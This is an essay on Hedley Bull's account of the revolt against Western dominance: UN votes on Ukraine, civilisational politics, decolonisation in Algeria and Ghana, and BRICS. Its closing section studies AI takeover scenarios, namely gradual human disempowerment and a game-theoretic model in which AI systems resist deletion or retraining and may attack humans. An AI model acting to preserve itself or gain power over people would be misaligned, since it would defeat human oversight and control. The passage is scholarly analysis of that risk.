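In October 2022, 143 states rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions in a vote on that question alone. More than 80 of them were in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Pacific. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, had explained the reasoning to the Security Council three days before the invasion. He said Africans had settled for their colonial borders because pursuing ethnically uniform states would have led to endless wars.

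China, India and South Africa abstained in both March and October 2022. Their abstentions are poor evidence of indifference to the rule, though many Western commentators read them that way. Under the Assembly's procedures, a state that abstains does not count as voting, so an abstention makes a resolution easier to pass than a vote against it would. India's representative said in the Security Council that every state must respect sovereignty and territorial integrity, then declined to vote for a text condemning Russia, India's largest arms supplier.

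Support also rose and fell with the wording. It dropped by 49 votes in the month between the resolution on annexation and the one on reparations, then returned to 141 by February 2023. The governments that withdrew their support in November were reacting to the idea that the Assembly should tell Russia to pay for the damage. Hardly any of them can have given up the rule against conquest that month and accepted it again by February.

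European governments have abstained too. In February 2025 the Security Council considered an American draft resolution that called for an end to the war but didn't mention Ukraine's territorial integrity. According to the United Nations, an amendment to add it won nine votes, but Russia vetoed it. Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia then abstained on the original text, and nobody supposes they did so out of indifference to Ukraine's borders.

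By 2026 the usual reason for abstaining was the peace talks. The United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026) reports Bahrain's explanation that the Gulf states abstained because negotiations were under way, some of which they had helped arrange. China, which also abstained, said the parties were at a critical stage. In *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine*, Massoud (2026) lists Brazil, India, South Africa and Saudi Arabia among the other abstainers.

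Still, the abstentions matter, because the rule is weaker if governments endorse it in general but will not say who has broken it. Wight made that complaint about the United Nations in 1960. China also said that the parties should address the "root causes" of the war, a phrase Russia uses for its complaints about NATO and the government in Kyiv. A state that talks this way does not defend conquest, but it makes conquest look more excusable. At least in this case, the states that abstained put their arms supplies, trade or mediation ahead of defending the rule.

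The United States is the hardest case for the instability hypothesis. It supported the February 2023 resolution. Two years later, according to the United Nations' *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation’s Invasion*, it voted against Ukraine's text and abstained on its own after European governments added a reference to Ukraine's territorial integrity. In 2026 it went further and asked for a separate vote on the paragraphs about territorial integrity and international law, which could have removed them, as Arab News' *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine* (2026) reports. Obozrevatel's *Генассамблея ООН приняла резолюцию о поддержке длительного мира в Украине* (2026) gives the count as 11 in favour, 69 against and 62 abstentions. On this occasion, at least, the leading Western power was more willing to drop the wording than most former colonies were.

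Russia does not fit the hypothesis either, since it had been a great power in the European society of states since the eighteenth century. It did not openly deny the rule. Vladimir Putin claimed to be acting in self-defence under the UN Charter, and Russia held referendums in the occupied regions so that it could speak of self-determination. His claim was no more convincing than Menon's defence of the seizure of Goa, and few governments accepted it. When Russia tried in September 2026 to have the occupied territories taken off the Assembly's agenda, it was the only committee member to vote for the proposal, according to 24 Канал's *Россия провалила голосование в ООН по вопросу о оккупации украинских территорий* (2026).

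### Appeals to civilisation

Several governments now speak of civilisations much as Third World leaders once spoke of nations. In March 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global Civilization Initiative, under which countries would respect the diversity of civilisations, value their own heritage, and increase cultural exchanges. He called peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom common human values, and said that countries should not impose their own values or models on others.

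This is quite conservative as a statement about international rules. It extends the old rule of non-intervention from armies to opinions. Bull had hoped for something similar, a *modus vivendi* between societies with different values. In June 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese proposal for an annual day of dialogue among civilisations, and Western governments saw no reason to object. Xi followed it in September 2025 with a Global Governance Initiative, whose first principle is sovereign equality.

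The initiative is more troubling in what it leaves to governments. Xi lists democracy and freedom among the common values, but each state decides what they mean at home and also speaks for its civilisation abroad. A Uyghur who objects to China's treatment of her religion is then arguing with the government that officially represents her culture. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council rejected, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions, a proposal merely to debate a UN report on abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among others, voted against the debate, preferring what Bull called the "conspiracy of silence". If shared culture governed these votes, Muslim governments should have been the first to demand a debate.

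BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and later enlarged, has no common culture to defend. Its members include countries with Hindu, Muslim, Orthodox and Catholic majorities, but they can agree on wanting a larger share in running international affairs. In the declaration from their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they reaffirmed the UN Charter and asked for changes to the Security Council and for more votes at the International Monetary Fund. Earlier that year, their foreign ministers had reportedly failed to agree on a joint statement because Egypt and Ethiopia would not endorse wording that favoured South Africa for a Council seat, which these states evidently consider worth having.

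However, BRICS members apply the Charter selectively. In Rio they condemned the strikes on Iran that June as a breach of international law, and also condemned attacks on Russian bridges and railways. They only recalled their national positions on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is hypocrisy, which Western governments have also practised. It damages the rule but does not replace it with another.

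Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, who has a doctorate in international relations, wrote in the January/February 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that he expects the countries of the global South to decide whether the next international order leans towards cooperation or fragmentation. He wants the West to offer them more power in international institutions, including permanent seats on the Security Council. He assumes that they still want to be in those institutions, and the demands made in Rio suggest that they do.

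Russia's appeal to civilisation differs from China's. Putin argued in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Russia's 2023 foreign policy concept describes the country as a civilisation in its own right. If the true political unit is a civilisation larger than the state, then a neighbour's border can divide a single political unit. China's version protects existing states from each other's values, though Beijing makes a claim like Russia's about Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Russia's version can justify dissolving a state whose independence Russia itself had recognised, and this is the kind of appeal to culture that conflicts with the common rules.

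Western governments have begun to talk this way too. The American National Security Strategy of December 2025 warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure", largely because of migration.

### Orders that organise diversity

Both the fear that cultural difference has broken the shared rules and the reassurance that it has not may start from the wrong idea of culture. Phillips and Reus-Smit, in *Culture and Order in World Politics*, reject both the view that order needs a single culture and the common reply that sovereignty makes culture irrelevant by confining it to domestic politics. They point out that anthropologists and sociologists gave up the idea of sealed and uniform cultures decades ago. All large political orders have contained many peoples and beliefs, and their rulers have had to organise this diversity.

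They call the resulting arrangements "diversity regimes", meaning norms that settle which political units are legitimate and which cultural differences count, and that link the two. Reus-Smit gives examples in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Rethinking Culture and Order in World Politics*. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 protected Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, but not Jews, Muslims or atheists. After the First World War, being a nation was a good claim to statehood in Europe, but colonial peoples who made the same claim were told they were not civilised enough. After decolonisation, sovereignty was open to all, and norms of multiculturalism and human rights accompanied it.

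People shape their demands to fit the available categories. In 1919 a movement that wanted a state had every reason to describe its people as a nation and play down their divisions. The order also created grievances among those its categories ranked low or left out. On this account, cultural liberation was a predictable response to the way the Western society of states had ranked cultures, not an intrusion of foreign values into it. Reus-Smit thinks a fair test of the present arrangements is how well they deal with grievances left over from empire.

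Amitav Acharya's *The Once and Future World Order* (2025) gives this some historical support. He argues that diplomacy, limits on war and co-operation between independent states appeared in many civilisations before the West became dominant, so they need not disappear as Western power declines. This counts against the idea that only one culture could have produced such rules, though it doesn't show whether governments will keep them.

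The best argument against Phillips and Reus-Smit starts from their own examples. The Ottoman sultan let recognised religious communities run many of their own affairs, and the Qing court had a special office for its Mongol and Tibetan subjects. Both empires had a centre that could decide which differences to recognise, but a society of equal states has none. If China, India and the European Union disagree about which differences deserve protection, they have to agree on how to settle the matter, and that again raises Wight's question of how much they must share to do so.

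Phillips and Reus-Smit could reply that centralised authority has often made orders less tolerant, as rulers forced their subjects to conform. That is a good reason to think that an order without central authority might be more tolerant, but a weaker reason to think that it would last. They also say that all international orders develop diversity regimes, but they define these regimes so broadly that it is hard to imagine an order without one. The concept is more useful for explaining what people fight over than for predicting when the fight will bring an order down.

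A chapter in *Culture and Order in World Politics* (2020) explains present appeals to civilisation rather well. It describes recent demands for stronger sovereignty as a container for cultural or civilisational difference. Sovereignty is the category the international order recognises, so governments present cultural claims as claims about sovereignty.

### What a real break would look like

States broke the rules of international society in 1900, in 1955 and in 1984, so breaches alone cannot show that cultural difference has destroyed them. Better evidence would be any of the following:

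- many governments recognising title to land that another state has taken by force;
- a government claiming authority over its neighbours in the name of a civilisation, and others accepting the claim;
- governments treating promises to culturally foreign states as less binding than promises to their own kind;
- a large group of states leaving the United Nations for a body with different rules of membership.

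Revolutionary Iran came close to breaking with diplomacy when it backed the students who seized the American embassy in 1979. It held 52 Americans for 444 days, but it kept its own embassies abroad. When a crowd stormed the Saudi embassy in Tehran in 2016, President Hassan Rouhani condemned the attack as unjustifiable. The Taliban have barred Afghan girls from secondary school since 2021, but they have repeatedly asked for Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations.

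Islamic State did reject the shared rules. In 2014 it declared a caliphate, claimed authority over all Muslims, and bulldozed part of the border between Iraq and Syria. It sought neither a seat at the United Nations nor embassies. No government recognised it, and Iraq, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States all fought it.

The first item on the list deserves the most attention. Only a handful of governments, such as North Korea's, have accepted Russia's annexations. Stacie Goddard and Abraham Newman argued in *International Organization* in 2025 that the more serious threat to sovereign equality comes from small cliques around powerful leaders, above all in Washington, who rank other states in a hierarchy. In January 2025, President Trump declined to rule out force to obtain Greenland from Denmark. An American peace plan that became public that November would have had the United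 States recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian, which went further towards accepting conquest than anything BRICS agreed in Rio.

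## Why Western dominance gave way

By the 1980s Western governments could no longer run the world as they had in 1900. Near the end of the 1984 essay that Bell and Thatcher reprint, Bull names "perhaps five factors" to explain why. He does not rank them or say whether the old order would have survived if one had been missing.

### The five causes

Bull starts with a political awakening, in which Asian, African, Caribbean and Pacific peoples stopped seeing Western rule as a fact of nature and realised that they could change it by organising. It began among small Western-educated groups and later spread to the masses. This awakening threatened colonial governments because they relied on the people they governed. In the 1930s the Indian Civil Service had only about a thousand senior officials for the more than 250 million people of British India, so Indians did most of the policing, tax collecting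 and record keeping. If enough of them refused, Britain would have to send many more of its own people or leave. Once movements had captured states, they could also use diplomacy to, in Bull's words, "drive wedges among their enemies".

His second cause is that Western powers became less willing to bear the burden of maintaining their position. The First World War destroyed European self-assurance and led Western governments to endorse national self-determination, which contradicted colonial rule. The Second World War left the European empires too weak to keep control as they had before. The awakening had also made force more expensive, and people began to doubt that colonies were profitable. West Germany and Japan were growing rich without colonies or great military power, which seemed to confirm an old liberal argument that empire was a bad bargain. Bull adds that many people in Europe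 and America wanted the colonies to be free on principle.

Bull may have dated the loss of confidence too early. The National Interest's *Heir to the Empire* (2018) agrees that Britain's economy could not sustain its military effort, but finds that a loss of self-belief emerged more forcefully in the 1960s, when India had been independent for over a decade. Losing the empire therefore probably caused some of the loss of confidence, so the shortage of money is a safer explanation for the end of Western dominance.

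The third cause is the rise of the Soviet Union, though Bull is ambivalent about it. Marx had little sympathy for nationalism. Stalin dropped his support for anti-imperialist movements while he was allied with Britain, and his later support for communist revolution put off nationalists who were not communists. The Soviet Union could never match Western economic aid, and its invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 turned some Third World anger against it. But it was the main centre of power outside Western Europe and North America, so a government in dispute with the West could turn to it for help. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam in 1956, for example, Egypt eventually got the money from Moscow.

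The fourth cause is a wider balance among the major powers. Bull points out that empires had often managed to contain their rivalries. The Papacy tried to contain the rivalry between Spain and Portugal, the Concert of Europe did the same for the European powers in the nineteenth century, and as late as 1900 the powers could send a joint force to China. After 1945 the divisions were much deeper, and the Soviet Union and the Western allies checked each other's interventions. China, Japan and Western Europe gave Third World governments further choices.

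The Suez crisis shows that the division could also be within the West. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to recover control of the canal, but the United States, Britain's closest ally, forced Britain to stop. According to Persuasion's *Britain Alone*, the Eisenhower administration made Britain choose between standing down and a collapse of the pound. The administration acted partly because it feared the attack would drive Arab and Asian governments towards Moscow, so the third and fourth causes worked together.

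The balance both helped and harmed weak states. Bull compares the Cold War to an understanding France and Spain reached in 1559, which made peace in Europe but let fighting continue in the Americas. The North Atlantic powers and the Soviet Union likewise kept war out of their own region while "exporting their military conflicts to the periphery". Angola and Vietnam had more diplomatic options than they would have had in 1900, but millions of people died in wars in which outside powers supplied weapons.

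Bull's fifth cause is a change in the legal and moral climate, which Third World states largely brought about themselves. They had votes at the United Nations and what he calls "the prestige of numbers", because they could claim to represent most of the world's people. They used both to rewrite the rules that had once justified their subjection. The West fought a "rearguard action" against the new texts. As an example, Bull cites a 1965 resolution that he says recognised a right to use force in wars of national liberation. He somewhat overstates the resolution, which recognised the legitimacy of the struggle and invited states to help. The General Assembly did not mention armed struggle in such a text until 1973.

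### The growth of the United Nations

Bull's fifth cause depends on when the new states joined the United Nations. The table gives the number of members at the end of each year, based on the UN's list of admissions. The last row is the current figure.

| Year | Members | Net change | Where most new members came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | | Founding members |
| 1950 | 60 | +9 | Asia |
| 1960 | 99 | +39 | Africa, Asia and Europe |
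| 1970 | 127 | +28 | Africa |
| 1980 | 154 | +27 | Africa, the Gulf and small islands |
| 1990 | 159 | +5 | Very small states |
| 2000 | 189 | +30 | The former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and small states |
| 2026 | 193 | +4 | No single region |

Seventeen states joined the United Nations in 1960, and all but Cyprus were African. Africa had 4 members in 1945 and 26 by the end of 1960.

The voting majority was mostly a result of decolonisation and cannot explain how decolonisation began. India, Indonesia and Ghana were independent before African and Asian states had anything close to a majority. The majority better explains how decolonisation ended. By the 1970s, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa faced a UN General Assembly in which former colonies set the agenda, and governments that traded with these three had to justify doing so. The large increase in UN membership in the 1990s came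 from the collapse of communist states, including the Soviet Union, which had itself helped to break up other empires.

### Neither a gift nor a plot

Bull rejects two accounts in which the colonial powers ended their empires by choice. One is the "Commonwealth myth" that Britain had always planned to free its colonies. The other, held by critics of neocolonialism, is that the colonial powers conspired to replace direct rule with indirect domination, which they had come to prefer. The accounts come from opposite political camps, but in both the colonised play no active part in ending colonial rule.

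Bull accepts that some late withdrawals, especially in Africa and the Pacific, were co-operative. He says they were possible only because "the will of the colonial powers had already been broken". He lists Indonesia, Indochina, Algeria, Suez, Cyprus and Vietnam among the defeats that broke it. A reviewer in The Irish Times (2023) gives a similar list for Britain alone, saying that insurgencies in Ireland, Iraq, India, Kenya, Cyprus, Malaya and Aden hastened the empire's end.

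Algeria is the most important case on Bull's list, since France had more at stake there than anywhere else. France had ruled Algeria since 1830 and treated it legally as part of France. About a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims, who had far fewer political rights. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, over 450 French soldiers had died by the end of 1955, when the government still called the fighting "law enforcement operations".

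The Socialist leader Guy Mollet came to power after the election of January 1956, having campaigned for a negotiated peace. Europeans in Algiers rioted when he visited in February. He gave way, and in March parliament voted his government special powers to fight the war.

The army then grew to a peak strength of 470,000, according to a table reproduced in *Algerian War* (2019). This was equal to about one per cent of metropolitan France's population, and more than 90,000 Algerian auxiliaries, known as harkis, served alongside it. The table lists the army's losses as 25,600 dead and 65,000 wounded. The war also contributed to a financial crisis, and in January 1958 France had to arrange about $650 million in credits from the International Monetary Fund, the United States and its European partners.

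Algerians suffered far more. *So much blood* reports that French accounts put the war's dead at half a million and Algerian accounts at 1.5 million, and that some historians' estimates are well below both. Estimates also vary for the number of harkis whom other Algerians killed as traitors at the end of the war. *The Algerian War, The Algerian Revolution* reports that historians estimate 15,000 to 30,000, while harki activists claim as many as 150,000.

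France lost the Algerian war without being defeated on the battlefield. As Musée de l'Armée's *The French Army and the Armée de libération nationale (1954-1958)* explains, the army broke up the bomb-planting networks in Algiers, closed off the Tunisian and Moroccan borders and regained the countryside, "at the cost of torture". But it could not make Algerians accept French rule, so France would have had to keep hundreds of thousands of men there indefinitely. Charles de Gaulle, who came to power in 1958 when the army and settlers brought down the Fourth Republic, offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959. He told a press conference in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. Some of his generals attempted a coup later that month. It failed, and Algeria became independent in July 1962.

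Bull's word "reverses" therefore fits Algeria only if it includes political defeats. Algeria is a strong example of his second cause, since France had the means to stay but decided that staying was not worth it. It also counts against the idea that independence was a gift, because de Gaulle made his offer nearly five years into a war that France had at first been determined to win.

The Gold Coast, now Ghana, is harder for Bull to explain. In February 1948 police in Accra fired on a march of former soldiers, and 29 people died in the riots that followed. Britain answered with a new constitution, though it jailed Kwame Nkrumah in 1950 for leading a campaign of strikes. His party won the election of February 1951 while he was in prison, and the governor released him to lead the government. After two more elections, Britain announced in September 1956 that the country would become independent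 on 6 March 1957.

Britain attacked Egypt six weeks after that announcement, so its defeat at Suez cannot explain why it left the Gold Coast. Most of the other defeats on Bull's list had not yet happened in 1951 either. Earlier events partly support his chronology. Britain had already left India after years of mass protest and a naval mutiny, and it could see from the Accra riots what might come next. But the riots, in which 29 people died, were a very small defeat compared with France's in Algeria. The Gold Coast had only a few thousand Europeans, most of whom did not mean to stay for life, so Britain could give way early without losing much.

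France's other African colonies are a better example of what Bull had in mind. Fourteen of them became independent in 1960, mostly without a war, though France fought a rebellion in Cameroon. De Gaulle had nearly half a million men committed to the war in Algeria and could not have wanted another one.

The same colonies are also the best evidence for the plot. France's agreements with most of the new governments kept French troops in several countries and maintained a currency tied to the franc. When Guinea voted in 1958 to leave at once, France withdrew its officials, removed equipment and cut off aid, which showed the others what they risked by leaving on less friendly terms. Bull is right that France was making the best of a position it could no longer hold, but the critics were also partly right, because French officials did plan the indirect influence that followed.

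Defeat did not always make colonial powers more willing to withdraw, either. France lost Indochina in 1954 and gave up Tunisia and Morocco in 1956, but many of its officers went to Algeria determined not to lose again.

### Ideas and institutions

Bull's list of causes doesn't show which mattered most, a problem that later scholars tried to solve. Spruyt (1997), in *The End of Empires*, sorts explanations into changes in the imperial state, in its relations with the colonies, and in the international system. Bull's list includes at least one cause of each kind. Spruyt also points out that a single outcome isn't enough to rank several possible causes. Bull was explaining a single event, the end of Western dominance. Separating the causes requires comparing empires that ended differently.

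In *Revolutions in Sovereignty*, Daniel Philpott (2001) defends the influence of ideas. He argues that nationalism and racial equality brought down the colonial empires, much as the Protestant Reformation had led to the system of sovereign states in Europe. In his account, converts to new ideas organise, protest and rebel until the old order can no longer be reconciled with what people believe. Ideas both shape people's identities and give them social power. These ideas reach governments through pressure from colonial nationalists, opponents of empire at home and rival superpowers.

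Bull tests the role of ideas by asking whether the change happened when and where they were strongest. He thinks it did, and that class, technology and the balance of power fit the timing less well. On the same grounds, he disputes that the British and French empires collapsed only because keeping them had come to take more money and lives.

Portugal's case gives Bull some support. Portugal was the poorest of the western European colonial powers, and by the late 1960s it was spending around 40 per cent of its budget on the military, yet it was the last to leave Africa. If costs alone had decided the matter, it should have left first. Its dictatorship censored the press and jailed opponents, so arguments against empire were much less able to spread there than in Britain.

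The timing supports Philpott's argument less than he suggests. Self-determination was already famous in 1919, yet the British and French empires grew after the First World War. They broke up after the Second World War, when the ideas had spread further but the imperial powers were also much weaker. Because these changes came together, comparing dates cannot easily show which one ended the empires. A dictatorship can also ignore burdens that would bring down an elected government, so even Portugal's case does not settle the question.

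Neta Crawford puts the decisive change much earlier. She counts seventy territories that became independent between 1945 and 1979, but argues in her chapter *Self-determination* (Crawford 2002) that their independence put into practice beliefs people had formed before the war. From about 1750 to the 1930s, reformers attacked slavery and forced labour, on which colonial rule depended. As governments gave up these practices, colonialism itself became harder to justify.

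In *Argument and Change in World Politics*, Crawford (2002) breaks a practical argument into a goal, a belief about what causes what, and an action that follows. A colonial official might argue that Africans should become prosperous, that only compulsion will get them to work, and that the government should therefore compel them. A critic can accept the goal but dispute the causal belief by showing that forced labour leaves villages poorer. The official then has to find another reason or change the policy, and the next critic starts from that new reason or policy.

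This account explains how sympathy for the colonised could affect policy before they were strong enough to force a change, which Bull leaves vague. It also suggests that ideas and costs cannot be fully separated, because having to treat people better made empire more expensive. After France abolished forced labour in its colonies in 1946, employers had to pay wages that attracted workers, and colonial subjects could demand the same pay and benefits as French citizens.

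Crawford's view that colonialism had lost its legitimacy by the 1930s is harder to reconcile with how determinedly the Dutch and the French fought to recover their colonies after 1945. She acknowledges powerful economic and balance-of-power explanations. Her chapter on them, *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation* (Crawford, 2002), opens by quoting a warning that we know how the story ends and tend to read it backwards, whether we describe a triumph won by national movements or careful preparation by the colonial state. Bull doesn't credit the colonial state with careful preparation, but he sometimes comes close to telling the story as a triumph of national movements.

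In *Ending Empire*, Hendrik Spruyt asks more narrowly why some imperial governments left quickly while others fought. He argues that it depended on how many people at home could block a concession. In a fragmented political system, hard-liners have more chances to veto any deal, so the government keeps fighting even when many of its members would prefer to negotiate. He compares democratic Britain, France and the Netherlands, then considers authoritarian Portugal. As Pitcher (2006) notes in a review, he also applies the theory to the Soviet Union's break-up and to Israel and the Palestinians.

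Mollet's change of course in 1956 fits this theory well. France had six prime ministers between the start of the Algerian revolt and the fall of the Fourth Republic less than four years later, and each depended on a coalition that a few dozen deputies could bring down. Algeria's settlers elected their own deputies. The constitution of 1958 gave de Gaulle a much stronger position, and he used referendums to bypass his opponents. In Britain, where one party usually had a majority, a cabinet that had decided to leave a colony could generally do so.

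But Britain also fought in Malaya, Kenya, Cyprus and Aden, and the weak French governments that could not leave Algeria did leave Tunisia and Morocco. The number of settlers and the legal status of a territory seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of vetoes. Spruyt's theory is also better at explaining how hard an empire would fight than why every European empire ended within about thirty years. Explaining that requires a cause that affected all of them, such as the political awakening that Bull put first.

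### BRICS and the five causes

In *Another Revolt Against the West?*, an essay for E-IR, Jason Ralph (2016) asked whether the causes Bull identified were at work again. He saw a kind of awakening in the BRICS countries' co-ordination of their positions. The United States seemed less willing to maintain its dominance after the Iraq war and the financial crisis, and China's rise suggested a new balance of power. He was cautious about all three causes, since scholars disagreed about whether America was declining and BRICS might be little more than an acronym used for leaders' photo opportunities.

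He was more confident about the prestige of numbers. If that prestige carries weight, he argued, states must partly accept the democratic idea that whoever speaks for more people has a better claim to be heard. That idea makes India's lack of a permanent seat on the Security Council hard to defend. But he also cited Andrew Hurrell and Ian Clark, two scholars in Bull's tradition, for the opposing case. A larger Council might represent more people and be less able to act, and one designed to restrain the United States might lose the support it needs to get anything done.

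Ten years later, BRICS is harder to dismiss as just an acronym. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates have joined, and its members have nearly half of the world's people. China also offers them trade and loans on a scale the Soviet Union never could. It has been Africa's largest trading partner since 2009, so a government that falls out with the United States can often find a buyer and a lender as well as a diplomatic ally.

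The second cause has changed the most. The United States is less willing to support the institutions it built, but it is still willing to use its power. During the Rio summit of July 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on any country that aligned itself with the "Anti-American policies of BRICS". The prestige of numbers has not given India a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. China, which already has one, has never been eager for India to join it.

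### "A measure of success"

Bull ends the essay by answering the dependency theorists, who held that the West still dominated. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who later led the UN trade conference at which the Group of 77 formed, had argued that raw materials tend to lose value against manufactured goods, so a country that once sold ten tonnes of cocoa to buy a tractor may later have to sell fifteen. Andre Gunder Frank went further, arguing that rich countries' development had made the others poor. On this view, political independence changes little because the profits still go abroad.

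Bull compares the 1980s with 1900 and finds it "difficult not to feel" that the revolt had "a measure of success". The dependency theorists were comparing the 1980s with equality, so both could be right. Each claim holds up better for some of the revolt's struggles than for others.

Bull is clearly right about equal sovereignty. Foreign consuls no longer try cases in Shanghai or Dubai. A dependency theorist can point out that foreign companies use investment tribunals to bypass local courts, much as British merchants once did. But governments can leave these arrangements, which China could not do under the treaty of 1842. India and South Africa both ended many of their investment treaties in the 2010s.

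The end of colonial rule is nearly as complete, and French Africa shows why it mattered. French troops and the currency agreements outlasted independence by decades, as the theory of neocolonialism would predict. But in 2022 and 2023, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger made the troops leave. Their military governments turned to Russia for help and may come to depend on it, but they could make that choice because they were sovereign.

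White minority rule in South Africa, the main remaining target of the struggle for racial equality in 1984, ended ten years later, when South Africans of every race voted in a national election. The dependency argument still has some force inside the country, where white people own a very large share of the land and wealth.

The dependency theorists were strongest on the economic struggle, and their record since is mixed. South Korea, a former colony, became rich by exporting to Western markets, which should have been very difficult if Frank was right. China's economy was smaller than Italy's in 1984 and is now the second largest in the world. Both governments directed investment and protected their industries, so some dependency theorists could cite them as proof that poor countries had to control their dealings with the world market. But about two-thirds of developing countries still depend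 on raw materials for most of their export income, according to the UN's trade and development body. Prebisch's 1950 description still fits those countries fairly well.

Nobody can measure cultural liberation in the same way, and Bull did not try to. Indian scientists still usually publish in English, for example, but whether this shows Western ascendancy or is just a useful habit depends on how they see it.

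Bull's phrase also implies that the revolt caused the whole change, although several of the causes he gives had other origins. The two world wars ruined the European empires, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for opposing the West. The revolt contributed most where people made colonial rule too expensive to continue, as in Algeria. It contributed less in places such as the Gulf, where Britain announced in 1968 that it would leave, mainly to save money, and some of the local rulers offered to pay for its troops to stay.

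## What such a contest would require of humans among AI systems

Bull's five causes explain how one set of dominated peoples changed its position, so they are also a rough list of what any dominated people might need. Nobody knows whether AI systems will come to do most of the world's work, control most of its wealth and make most of its decisions, while humans live on at the margins. If that happened, humans would be in something like the position of Asians and Africans in 1900, and it would matter which of Bull's causes could work for them.

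Few writers have made this comparison. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, a chapter from a book about empire, Lobo likens humans today to the Aztecs or the Māori just before Europeans arrived. He doubts that kind rulers would solve the problem. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct towards people. Lobo replies that Canada and Australia harmed Indigenous children in boarding schools meant to replace their culture with a Western education, and that Latin Americans rebelled against "Mother Spain". Lobo does not use Bull's list, and no published work seems to apply it to AI. Doing so is an inference from Bull's essay that neither Bull nor Lobo made.

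An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Europeans came from elsewhere with their own states and laws, whereas humans are building the AI systems and currently write all the rules about them. The peoples in revolt had to win most of what Bull describes, while humans already have much of it and would mainly have to keep it.

### Control of states

The first cause Bull gives for the revolt is a political awakening that led people to capture the state and use it. Humans now run every state, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they could keep running them and still lose their influence.

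People keep institutions working in their interest partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because institutions need them, which is easier to overlook. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A government that lets its people become sick, ignorant or furious usually suffers for it.

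Suppose AI systems take over most of this work. The government collects most of its revenue from the profits AI generates, so it loses little if its citizens are badly educated. Its police and army rely on machines, so it no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections continue, but ministers depend on AI advice about what the law is and how to change it. Nobody has to plan this, because each office and company replaces people when machines are cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.

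Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. Colonial history also supports their argument. Indians could threaten British rule by refusing to work for it. If machines had been able to police the country and collect taxes, Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation would have been a much weaker threat.

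The awakening might also be harder. Colonial subjects could see who ruled them, but people in this scenario might have rising incomes and no visible ruler to resent. Some would also benefit from the situation. Lobo expects unscrupulous people to use AI to take freedoms away from others, much as some native leaders collaborated with colonisers. The Third World coalition held together partly because its members had all experienced racial contempt. It isn't clear what would unite a shareholder in California with a worker in Kenya who labels data for AI companies.

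This decline may not be inevitable. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Humans would likewise have institutions in place when advanced AI arrived, though the comparison is limited because Norway still needs its people as nurses and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power declines. That is a large assumption, because AI development currently depends on chip factories, power grids and stable governments, and a society losing control of its institutions might not maintain all of these.

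### Making exclusion costly

Bull's second cause was that Western powers became less willing to maintain their dominance, partly because the peoples they ruled had made it harder to maintain. Humans can make themselves hard to exclude as long as AI systems depend on them for electricity, chips, repairs and legal permission to operate. Capable robots, and AI-run companies that owned their own power stations, would remove much of this leverage.

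In colonial history, rulers' dependence on the people they ruled protected those people only some of the time. In India and most of Africa, Europeans needed local labour, so strikes and boycotts could hurt them. In much of Australia and North America, settlers mainly wanted land, and they drove out or killed many of the people living on it. But a ruler's need for labour does not guarantee decent treatment, since Caribbean planters needed workers badly and used slaves.

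Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to give each side a reason to preserve the other. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Without such rights, they argue, a company will want to delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system will have reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

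- If both sides attack, each gets 1,000.
- If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.
- If neither attacks, each gets 3,000.

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. A promise not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for some computing time, and each side gains 3. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking, which would have ended the trade.

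The calculation assumes that the parties value later gains as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that parties who value later gains less would just need more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only about 3,000, so attacking yields more. The numbers are only illustrative, and more valuable trade would change the result. Still, peace in this model requires both sides to be very patient. It also requires trust, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade.

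Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. But Hindus and Muslims in one city live under the same government. Britain and China did not, and Britain went to war with its trading partner in 1839 partly to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein partly answer this objection when they write, of AI systems at the mercy of humans, that anyone whom others may freely destroy will receive offers that "resemble threats". In an order that AI systems dominated, humans would be the ones who needed a court to protect them, and without one they could expect bargains like the Treaty of Nanking.

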